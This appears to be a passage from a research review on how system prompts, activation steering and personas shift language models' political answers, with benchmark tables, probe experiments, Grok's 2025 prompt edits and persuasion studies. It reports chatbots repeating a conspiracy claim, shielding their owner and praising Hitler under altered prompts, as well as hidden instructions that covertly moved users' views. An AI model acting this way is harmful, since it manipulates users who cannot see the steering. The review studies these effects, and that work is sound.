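| Mistral Large | 83.6 | 81.7 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 82.9 | 14.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9 | 68.4 | 10.8 |

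Geng and colleagues found that adding a sentence stating how the instructions ranked brought little improvement. Emphasising the specific instruction helped more, at least for GPT-4o, Claude and Llama 70B.

An appeal to authority can influence a model more than the system role does. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) describes another result from Geng and colleagues, who put both conflicting demands in the user message and attributed them to sources of different standing. The pairs were a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, and a majority and a minority. Models followed the more authoritative source much more reliably than they followed a system prompt. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the authoritative demand came after the task and the system prompt's demand came before it. Still, it suggests that these models had learned more about authority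 from ordinary text than from the markers that separate system and user prompts.

### Scores for newer models

Many 2026 models follow the system prompt much more reliably. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system and user prompts. On average, the configurations followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time, with closed models averaging 88.7% and open-weight models 78.6%. The group of tests closest to political opinion covered rules about permitted topics and stances, such as a ban on disparaging something.

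| Model | All system–user conflicts | Topic and stance rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 97.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 72.6% |
| Average of 32 | 84.6% | 93.8% |

The rise since 2024 is partly due to an easier test. Many of the rules are prohibitions, which a model can satisfy by refusing, whereas the models Geng and colleagues tested had to write text in the required way. Some system prompts also told the model to ignore attempts to override them.

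Training seems to account for much of the remaining variation between models. Laddha and colleagues gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions on tasks such as naming data fields or choosing where to save a file. When a system instruction came first and a conflicting one followed, Qwen 3 models followed the system instruction 6–17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 models 12–42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow its ranking of instructions, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. These shares leave out replies that followed neither instruction. With those included, the gpt-oss figures fall to 35% and 51%.

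The same experiment shows that the message role itself affects which instruction gpt-oss follows. When the developer's instruction came last, gpt-oss followed it about 88% of the time in a real developer message and 54–63% of the time as labelled text in a user message. The wording and order were the same, so the developer role increased compliance by at least 25 percentage points.

Not every recent model works this way. Of the eight models tested in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), some favour the system prompt, some favour the user prompt, and some favour neither. In the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. The study tested conflicts over formatting, vocabulary and style, and leaves open whether models resolve conflicts over meaning the same way.

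### Other reasons a system prompt might do less

A system prompt might also be weak because it is far from the question. Laddha and colleagues moved the system instruction from before the competing instruction to after it, which increased how often the system instruction won by 20–48 percentage points in Qwen 3 and 12–20 in gpt-oss. Even then, it won more than half the time in only three of ten Qwen 3 set-ups. Most instructions were a single line, so this measures the effect of coming last more than that of distance. Inserting neutral text of different lengths between a political persona and the question would measure the effect of distance directly.

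An earlier instruction can win over a later one. When Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting instructions in the same message, the first won 72–95% of the time, compared with 23–63% when the instructions were in separate messages. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B probably received system and user text as one message because they have no system role, so results about separate messages may not apply to them.

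Long conversations might weaken a system prompt further. The model still receives it at every turn, but it makes up a shrinking share of the text, and the model's own earlier replies start to work like example answers. Ten replies in a socialist's voice could reinforce a socialist persona, while ten balanced replies could undermine it. In conflicts, all six models in the table above scored higher on Zhang and colleagues' formatting task when it included one earlier exchange than on the single-turn version. However, two turns are too few to show what happens after fifty. Conversation length also can't explain the weak system prompts in Bianchi and colleagues' study, where each prompt contained only one test question.

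Vague wording is a more plausible cause there. McCauley and colleagues tested firmer wording on 99 rules by adding clauses such as one telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%, and Qwen 3 235B's rose from 33.1% to 70.6%. However, a ban on a word is already clear, so this is stronger evidence that firmness helps than that detail does. The political evidence on detail is mixed. Longer descriptions helped in Debevc and colleagues' larger models but added little in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment.

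Finally, a persona may conflict with training that favours even-handed answers on politics. An explicit, detailed instruction can override that training. For example, Bućan and colleagues' revolutionary leftist persona almost eliminated neutral answers. A one-sentence role may have less effect, which might be why GPT-4.1's answers hardly shifted in Bianchi and colleagues' tests.

Hints can also override the default, despite OpenAI's rule about explicit instructions. In Timoneda's conversations, for example, GPT-5.5's answers on abortion followed the user's views without any instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, which is partly a target for future training.

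### What conflict tests can explain about opinions

Most political experiments don't give the model conflicting instructions. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, for example, a model could obey both prompts by answering the user's yes/no question as a left-wing person. Even a model that always ranked the user above the developer would have had no reason to drop the role, so that ranking can't by itself explain why the role had so little effect.

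Zhang and colleagues' test is a better guide, because it measures the effect of moving the rules to the system prompt when the user doesn't contradict them. Scores fell by about 4 points on average, compared with 56 when the user contradicted the rules. Claude 3 Sonnet lost 12.5 points, but no other model in the table lost more than 5.4, and Qwen 2 72B gained slightly. If personas behave like formatting rules, the system prompt would be slightly weaker than the user prompt in an ordinary political questionnaire, but still effective.

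A model's record in conflicts is also a poor guide to how well it follows a political persona. DeepSeek V3.1 followed the system prompt in 71.1% of McCauley and colleagues' conflicts, well below average. But when Fu and colleagues gave five models a persona in the system prompt, the persona explained the most variation in political position in DeepSeek V3.1. Its low conflict score came largely from rules about using tools, and it did well on rules about topic and stance. But those stance rules mostly cover what a model should avoid, while a persona requires it to take a side.

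Conflicts over opinion also allow compromise. A model with a socialist system prompt and a conservative user could take a moderate position, whereas a reply can't be both entirely in English and entirely in French. Counting which prompt wins would miss such compromises, so a political test should measure how far the user's instruction shifts the answer. The invented scores below run from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

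| System prompt | User prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a socialist | Question only | −8 |
| Answer as a conservative | Question only | +6 |
| Answer as a socialist | Answer as a conservative | +2 |
| Answer as a conservative | Answer as a socialist | −5 |

Used alone, the two personas score 14 points apart. When the user asks for a conservative, the score moves from −8 to +2, or 10/14 = 71% of the way to the user's side. When the user asks for a socialist, it moves from +6 to −5, or 11/14 = 79%. The average is 75%, and the 8-percentage-point gap arises because this model moves left a little more readily than right. Testing only one pairing would have mixed the model's own politics with its treatment of the two prompts.

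The 75% would still reflect both rank and order, because the user's instruction comes last. Laddha and colleagues' method could separate the two effects by sending the developer's persona once as a real system prompt and once as labelled text in a user message at the same point in the conversation. If the user's pull stayed at 75% both times, the system role would have no effect of its own on the model's politics.

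## Measurements inside the model

Conflict tests, like most experiments on political steering, examine only what a model writes. If a model told to answer as a socialist gives its usual answer, the text doesn't show whether the instruction had no effect inside the model or had an effect that something later overrode. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, researchers can try to tell these cases apart by examining the numbers the model computes as it produces its answer.

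### Probes and interventions

A model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 activations per token.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations. For example, if a model had only two activations and the weights were 1 and −1, the probe would be the first activation minus the second. Researchers run labelled texts through the model, such as left-wing and right-wing statements, and choose weights that give the two groups different sums. They then test the probe on texts they didn't use to choose the weights.

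| Text | Activations | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Average left-wing text | (1, 3) | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Average right-wing text | (3, 1) | 3 − 1 = +2 |
| New text | (2.5, 1.5) | 2.5 − 1.5 = +1 |

The probe classifies the new text as right-wing. Its weights also define a direction, (1, −1), that points from left-wing to right-wing. In an activation intervention, researchers add a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it is running, and the remaining layers use the altered numbers. Adding 1.5 times the direction to the left-wing average, (1, 3), gives (2.5, 1.5), which raises the score from −2 to +1. Researchers can also remove the direction, which turns (1, 3) into (2, 2), with a score of zero.

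An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations changes the answer, they do affect the output. A very large change can garble the text, so researchers need to check that the replies still make sense.

### A political direction in the activations

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a political direction in Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna models with 7 billion parameters. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians and started the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". Before the model wrote any more, they recorded the activations of its attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They then used a separate probe for each head to predict the politician's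 position on a liberal–conservative scale calculated from votes in Congress.

For the best head in each model, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of about 0.85, which fell to about 0.15 when the team shuffled the politicians' scores. To check whether the models had only memorised facts about famous politicians, the team applied the same probes to 400 news outlets without retraining them. The correlations with the outlets' political slant were 0.72–0.80. This shows that the models place well-known politicians and news outlets along a shared direction. It is weaker evidence about how they represent an unfamiliar argument, because outlets have reputations too.

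The team then pushed activations along this direction while the models wrote about nine issues. The correlation between the strength of the push and how conservative the text was came to 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two. The push worked most reliably on immigration and abortion. The prompt was the same every time, so the shift couldn't have come from added text or from the model repeating political words in its instructions, as it might with a persona.

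In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to change Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the Political Compass Test. They found the 256 attention heads, a quarter of the total, that best distinguished liberal from conservative texts. They then shifted each head's activations along the line between its averages for the two groups. In English, this moved the compass score in the intended direction with all 11 wordings of the prompt. Directions calculated from English texts also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so they probably capture more than English political vocabulary.

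The intervention also made some answers unusable. The table shows the average number of refusals and irrelevant replies to the test's 62 propositions at the intervention strength used for the main English result.

| Language | No intervention | Pushed towards conservative | Pushed towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
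| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

When pushed in the liberal direction in Turkish, the model gave usable answers to fewer than half of the propositions, so that score isn't comparable with the original one. The English and Slovenian results are much less affected by this problem.

One direction doesn't contain all of a model's politics. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. When Tam pushed the model to the left, it completed "Medicare for All would" by praising the policy as fairer and more effective. When pushed to the right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed an apparently invented quotation to a real congressman. Removing the direction didn't make the model neutral, since it then called the policy "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests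 that partisanship may occupy several directions or re-emerge in later layers. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, also warn that using a single axis can conflate separate political concepts.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with interventions as ways to steer Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and prompting outperformed every intervention method they tested. Interventions aren't generally a better way to steer a model, but they are more useful for finding out which activations affect an answer.

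### Refusals and missing capability

A model that refuses to argue for a political position may have learned to refuse, or it may be unable to do what the prompt asks. Kabir (2025) argues in *When Models Refuse* that inability explains some refusals. The paper introduces "ideological depth", which combines how reliably a model follows political instructions with how many distinct political features its activations contain. To count features, Kabir used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

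Kabir gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B 126 political statements, with a liberal persona, a conservative persona or none. Some prompts also included liberal or conservative arguments. Telling the models to answer as a conservative had more effect than giving them conservative arguments. Gemma adopted both personas readily, whereas Llama often refused the conservative one, especially on contentious social topics. Similarly, shifting the models' activations in a conservative direction made Gemma's answers more conservative but mostly made Llama refuse.

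On average, a statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. When Kabir switched off 71 of Gemma's most important political features, the model refused much more often on most topics. Kabir concludes that Llama's refusals come from a lack of capability rather than from safety rules.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears. The 7.3 figure counts every feature that a political statement activated, including any unrelated to politics. The two autoencoders were also trained by different projects on different texts, which Kabir acknowledges could affect the comparison. Switching off 71 features may have disrupted Gemma more generally, and some of its replies did stop following instructions. Switching off 71 equally active non-political features would show how much of the increase in refusals was specific to politics.

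Other interventions on Llama 3.1 8B also suggest that it can give conservative answers on at least some topics. Gurgurov and colleagues pushed the model in a conservative direction in English and got a usable answer to every proposition, and Tam's intervention produced conservative arguments. Llama may still lack what it needs to give conservative answers on particular topics, or it may have learned to refuse when a prompt asks for a conservative view on them. Kabir's experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

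### Predicting which instruction wins

*How Language Models Choose Sides* used probes to study conflicts between system and user prompts over format, wording and style. The probes predicted which instruction the model would follow, with 0.93–0.97 accuracy, where guessing would give 0.5. The outcomes of some conflicts are easy to predict without looking inside the model, so the table also shows the accuracy of predictions based only on the type of conflict, the style of the two prompts and which prompt contained which demand.

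| Model | Best probe | Prediction without activations | Where the probe took its reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | End of the prompt |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.75 | End of the reply |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.93 | 0.77 | Start of the reply |

The Llama result is the most informative because the measurement was taken before the reply began. Qwen was measured at the end of its reply, when it had already followed one of the instructions, so a probe could detect the outcome from what the model had written.

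The paper also reports that equally accurate probes pointed in different directions, although the accuracies on Llama varied from 0.81 to 0.92 to 0.97 across the three fitting methods. The directions were nearly unrelated, with average cosine similarities of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30 between pairs (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). For example, suppose that two activations are both +1 whenever the model follows the system prompt and both −1 whenever it follows the user. A probe that uses only the first activation and one that uses only the second would both be perfectly accurate, but their directions would be at right angles. If later layers use only the first activation, changing the second would not affect the model's output.

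The causal tests showed a mismatch between how well a direction separated the two outcomes and how much it changed the model's behavior. They used four conflicts in Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts in the full benchmark. The team fitted a probe to each conflict, averaged the probes' directions and pushed the activations along the result. This raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, excluding garbled replies. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%.

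In two of the conflicts, over list formats and opening greetings, the intervention worked whichever instruction was in the system prompt. The model must therefore still have had access to a system instruction that it would normally have ignored. In the conflict between plain English and JSON (a data format), the intervention worked when the system prompt asked for plain English but not when it asked for JSON. It also worked in only one direction in a conflict over verb tense. In those two cases, the intervention may have pushed the model towards a particular style rather than towards the system prompt.

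These results support the idea that a model can process a system prompt and still not follow it when instructions conflict. However, the mechanism may not apply to political personas. In Qwen and gpt-oss, probes trained on one category of conflict predicted the outcome in other categories with average accuracies of only 0.50 and 0.56.

### Whether a persona changes what the model treats as true

A persona prompt might change only what a model writes, or it might also change how the model represents the claims it makes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using personas from the past, whose beliefs include some that science has since rejected. The 15 personas were ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from particular periods. The team mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and repeated key tests on Qwen 3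 8B.

The team created each persona in four ways:

- A system prompt described the person's identity, era, style of speech and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 first-person questions and answers gave facts about the person's life without naming them. The system prompt was empty.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trained the model on a written account of the person's voice and worldview, then on descriptions of itself in character.

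For comparison, the team studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.

They trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements of fact. For each persona, they used it to score 120 false claims that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They compared these with false claims that the person would have rejected on the same topics. They adjusted the scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

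The team also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they inserted a reply in which the model asserted the claim, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

With the system prompt, the model gave the persona's identity in every test. But neither the prompt nor the biographical examples changed its internal measure of truth much, and ordinary fine-tuning changed it only slightly more. The table shows the results of the three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B.

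| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The bottom row covers different claims, and its truth score comes from the ones that deny or endorse historical atrocities. Models given only a system prompt or biographical examples defended the persona's false beliefs even less often than the fine-tuned models did. The fine-tuned models often stayed in character when they withdrew a claim.

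With a system prompt, false claims that a persona would have believed gained slightly in truth score relative to false claims it would have rejected. This held for all 15 personas, but the believed claims still scored much closer to false than to true. A model could therefore write convincingly as Darwin while its activations still represented the existence of the aether as false.

It isn't clear that this result extends to political opinions. Whether the aether exists is a question of fact, but "the state should cap rents" is a judgement about policy, and a probe trained on facts may not measure anything meaningful there. Even with factual claims, Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is. They found that the direction separating beliefs a persona would accept from those it would reject was almost at right angles to the truth direction.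 This makes it less likely that the probe was only detecting what the persona would say, but it could still have been tracking plausibility. A claim's truth score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (correlation 0.21).

A political version of the experiment found much larger changes. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, used one-sentence system prompts such as "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They trained truth probes on uncontroversial facts without a persona, then applied them to 360 statements on contested subjects such as climate change and election integrity. For claims that liberals usually endorse, the median probability of truth from the main probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 86% with no system prompt, 98% with the liberal persona and well below 50% with the conservative persona. The same probe remained accurate on uncontroversial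 facts.

The personas also changed how the model related political words to moral ones. With no system prompt, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" had almost no correlation with its position between "good" and "bad" (0.02). With the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" tended to be closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75). The same was true of words closer to "conservative" with the conservative persona (0.79).

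Contested claims may be easier to shift than settled science. The two teams also took their readings at different points, Sturgeon and colleagues at the last token of the statement and Kozlowski and colleagues at the last token of the whole prompt, when the model was about to answer in character. The second reading may partly reflect the coming answer. In their analysis of word meanings, Kozlowski and colleagues found that averaging over all tokens after the system prompt roughly halved the differences between the personas. Taking both readings on both sets of claims would show how much the position matters.

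### What this means for weak instructions

Llama 3.1 8B barely responded to the one-sentence role in Bianchi and colleagues' system prompt. The model probably has a usable distinction between left and right, because Tam changed its output by pushing along one, as did Gurgurov and colleagues. Kozlowski and colleagues also showed that a one-sentence system prompt can change the model's political representations, so something else must have kept the role from changing the answers.

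The four unrelated sample questions in Bianchi and colleagues' user prompt are a plausible cause. Researchers could test this by using a probe to measure the model's position on a political direction at the end of the prompt, with and without the samples. If the samples moved the reading back towards the baseline, they would be weakening the role. If the reading stayed left-wing or right-wing but the answer didn't change, the problem would be in a later step, such as how the model turns its activations into a "Yes" or "No". The test would need to use the same compressed copy of the model that Bianchi and colleagues ran.

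Training that favours certain answers could also override a persona. In Kozlowski and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B rarely denied climate change, even with the conservative persona. This is consistent with training overriding the persona, but the model's factual knowledge about the climate could also explain it.

None of these experiments shows whether political text has more effect in the system prompt or the user prompt. Kim and colleagues put politicians' names in the user message and the start of the reply, and Kozlowski and colleagues put personas in the system prompt. Both methods changed the activations, but the teams used different text and measures. A direct test of placement would put Kozlowski and colleagues' persona sentence in each prompt in turn and compare how far it moved the activations and the answers.

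GPT-4.1 also hardly responded to the one-sentence role, but outside researchers can't run such tests on it because OpenAI doesn't release its activations. They also lack access to the activations of most of the commercial models that shifted strongly under longer personas, so these measurements can't yet explain why the most extreme personas sometimes had less effect than milder ones.

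## Deployed chatbots and their effect on readers

Outside researchers can learn about a commercial model by comparing its answers before and after its owner edits the system prompt. The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X and in a standalone app. xAI keeps a public repository of prompts for both versions.

### Grok's prompt changes in 2025

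The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* and PolitiFact describe most of the changes below. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes the wording from early July.

| Date in 2025 | Change | Answers that users or reporters saw |
|---|---|---|
| February | Someone altered Grok to protect Musk | Grok would not name Musk as a spreader of misinformation |
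| May | An employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled the warning |
| May | xAI told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media | On 16 May, Grok declined to say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 or 7 July | xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and not to avoid substantiated "politically incorrect" claims | Grok replied that the left was associated with more violence, and later praised Hitler; xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" line |
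| 11 July | xAI told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" mainstream media | Grok, which on 8 July had called the number of genders "potentially infinite", now put it at two |
| 15 July | xAI restored a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers | Later changes moved answers back towards neutral |

Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media". He also objected to its answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation. According to New England Public Media (2025), Grok's answer was at first misinformation and disinformation, but after Musk promised to "fix that by morning", it changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns.

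Grok 4 also showed a political shift that xAI did not attribute to any instruction. When asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and, knowing that xAI had made it, searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the instruction xAI then added, which requires answers to come from "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) dates this fix to 15 July.

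### The New York Times test

The New York Times measured these changes by running xAI's old system prompts through Grok's API and asking 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. With the 11 July prompt, more than half the answers were further right than before, mostly on government and the economy. Answers on social topics such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the social answers became more left-wing. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* adds that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral.

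The reporters also asked the questions of a business version that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The difference suggests that the prompt caused much of the public version's tilt.

The Grok case also shows that a short instruction can shift a deployed chatbot's political answers. "Be politically incorrect" mentions no party or position, yet it changed answers on economics. But xAI's prompts contained other instructions too, and the number of questions whose answers changed doesn't measure how far each answer moved.

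Rerunning Grok's old system prompts gives much better evidence of their effect than comparing its posts from June and July. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, between two of the prompt changes, so a different answer that week could have come from a new prompt, a new model or both. Developers can also retrain a model without changing its name. Running every prompt on one fixed model rules out model changes as the cause, but running each prompt on the model in use at the time would not.

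Search results are another possible cause. The bot on X draws on live posts and web pages, which change daily, so the same model with the same prompt can give a different answer a week later. The posts a user is replying to also become part of the prompt.

The published prompts may be incomplete too, and a replay can only test the prompts that xAI chose to publish. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts partly on a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but Willison found no such line in the history of its published prompts. Kröger and Barkett (2025) note in *Don't Change My View* that xAI never released the altered prompt behind the South Africa posts.

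### Text that API customers can't see

An API request with no system prompt may still include text that the customer didn't write. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the American midterm elections. Antipov (2026) reports in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* that each Grok request carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the team could neither read nor change. Parikh thinks they may be hidden instructions, but they could also be something ordinary, such as a description of the search tool.

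The question told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge, and both could search the web. Convovo asked it three times for each of 479 races. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Party favoured in those answers | Democrats, 97.4% | Republicans, 91.7% |
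| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Races refused all three times, with candidates named and search off | 43 of 479 | 441 of 479 |

The percentages leave out refusals. GPT chose a Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok chose a Republican in 66% of all its answers.

The last row suggests that search contributed to Grok's choices. Grok's answers cited X in 41% of cases and a conservative voter guide in 39%, while GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. But the second test also supplied the candidates' names and parties, so search wasn't the only thing that changed. Turning off search without changing the question would isolate the effect of search, although a model that lacks the candidates' names may be unable to answer.

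The consumer apps refused to answer the same question. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, said that ChatGPT is designed to be objective by default and that the API test does not reflect what its users see. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get the apps to recommend candidates, and the choices largely matched those from the API. The apps' refusals therefore seem to hide a preference that the models still express when prompted differently.

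### Whether readers notice slant

A shift in a model's questionnaire answers matters to the public only if people notice it or change their minds because of it. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed Americans pairs of answers to political questions and collected 180,126 judgements of which answer was more slanted and in which direction. Respondents saw most models as left-leaning, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this.

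When the team then told the models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence and respondents saw less slant in them. One short instruction can therefore change how fair a chatbot seems, but perceived slant also depends on the reader. Readers may see slant in an accurate answer because they dislike the facts, or miss it in a one-sided answer because they don't know what was left out.

### Whether steered chatbots change minds

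In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot with a hidden liberal instruction, a hidden conservative one or neither. Participants gave their opinions on little-known policies and divided a city's budget between services. Their answers moved towards the chatbot's side, even when that side opposed their own party. People have few fixed views on obscure policies, so their opinions on them are easier to shift.

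Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, used more familiar topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Their 1,523 American participants considered one proposal on each. A random draw determined whether a participant chose "Support" or "Oppose" immediately or first discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes.

The team had already measured the models' positions, so it could pick conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning models for every topic. The system prompt told the model to argue its assigned side in half of these conditions, and only to stay on topic and behave naturally in the other half. Since the same models were used in both halves and only the system prompt differed, comparing them shows the effect of the steering.

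The table gives odds ratios, which show how much each condition multiplied the odds of a conservative answer compared with participants who had a balanced conversation or no conversation. Odds are the probability of an answer divided by the probability of the alternative, so a 50% chance is odds of 1.

| System prompt | Conservative-leaning model | Liberal-leaning model | First divided by second |
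|---|---|---|---|
| Behave naturally | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Argue the assigned side | 2.16 | 0.65 | 3.32 |

A conservative-leaning model and a liberal-leaning one had practically the same effect on participants without steering, but steering the models made participants' views diverge. The team estimates the ratio at 3.36 from unrounded figures, and dividing the rounded figures, 3.32 by 0.98, gives about 3.4.

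The steering added 10.6 percentage points on average. An odds ratio of 3.36 would raise a 50% chance to 77%, a much larger change, but it would raise a 90% chance only to 97%. Many participants' politics already made one answer likely, which helps explain the lower average.

The study's headline average of 3.5 points combines steered and unsteered conversations, so it doesn't measure the effect of either type alone. The estimate for unsteered models was −0.2 points, with a margin of error that excludes the smallest effect the team had decided in advance to count as meaningful. A model's usual lean therefore had no detectable influence in a single conversation. Small effects could still build up in people who use the same assistant every day, but a three-minute test can't show this.

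The experimenters gave the steered models only a gentle instruction, and 60% of those models' conversations ended on the assigned side, compared with 50% for unsteered models. Participants never told the model their view beforehand, and the experimenters chose which side the model was assigned, so accommodation to the user's politics can't explain the result. Participants shifted less when the model argued against their own party, but the team had predicted no difference and wants others to replicate this finding.

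Aldahoul and colleagues point out that their average effect is larger than that of campaign advertisements, which typically move vote choice by about one or two points. The comparison is loose, because a position on a single policy is easier to change than a vote. They also asked participants for their position straight after the conversation, and the effects of advertisements usually fade within days or weeks.

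### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

Both companies make balanced answers the default and let customers change that default. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec permit general persuasive content such as speeches and debate points, but not material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies also bar customers from using its services for political campaigning or lobbying.

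Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should by default give even-handed answers and be reticent about its personal opinions on contested issues. It should generally go along with businesses that want to change these defaults, within limits set elsewhere in the document. A party or a magazine could therefore run a Claude chatbot that openly argues for its views, and a user could ask for a one-sided essay. However, Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits deceptive election content and the targeting of individual voters, including with tailored messages.

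OpenAI's and Anthropic's bias evaluations mainly test user prompts. In OpenAI's evaluation, strongly charged liberal questions reduced objectivity the most. Neither company's score measures how far a customer's political system prompt would shift the model, because both companies treat that shift as the customer's choice. A good score for ChatGPT or Claude therefore doesn't cover other products built on the same models.

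### For steerable answers, against hidden steering

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) argue for steerability, a model's ability to adopt a requested perspective faithfully, as one of several options. People disagree about values, so a model with one fixed outlook will serve some of them badly. With a steerable model, a student could hear a socialist's best argument and a conservative's reply, and a religious charity could offer an assistant that shares its outlook. Aldahoul and colleagues add that political neutrality has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to name a single setting that would suit everyone.

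The main drawback of a steerable model is that people may ask only for views they already hold. The model can also misrepresent the side it is asked to speak for. When ChatGPT-3.5 answered as the AfD's leader, its answers agreed more with two rival parties than with the AfD.

These arguments depend on the reader knowing about the steering. Aldahoul and colleagues warn that a company or government with a popular model could influence users' attitudes without their realising it, whereas newspaper readers can usually choose a paper whose politics they know. Patrick Murphy, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about Grok, argued that such a tool could sway public opinion and mobilise voters. Kröger and Barkett also worry about this concentration of influence and note that system prompts are easy to edit.

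The persuasion experiments show that a hidden instruction can change people's answers, but not that hiding it makes a difference. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that people are less on guard when a chat looks purely informative, yet every steered participant in their experiment was unaware of the steering. Telling half of the steered participants "this assistant has been asked to argue for one side" would test this. If the label halved the effect, disclosure would protect readers, but if it changed nothing, steering would be a concern even when companies disclose it.

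### American rules on disclosure

A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and the order discourages agencies from demanding the model's parameters.

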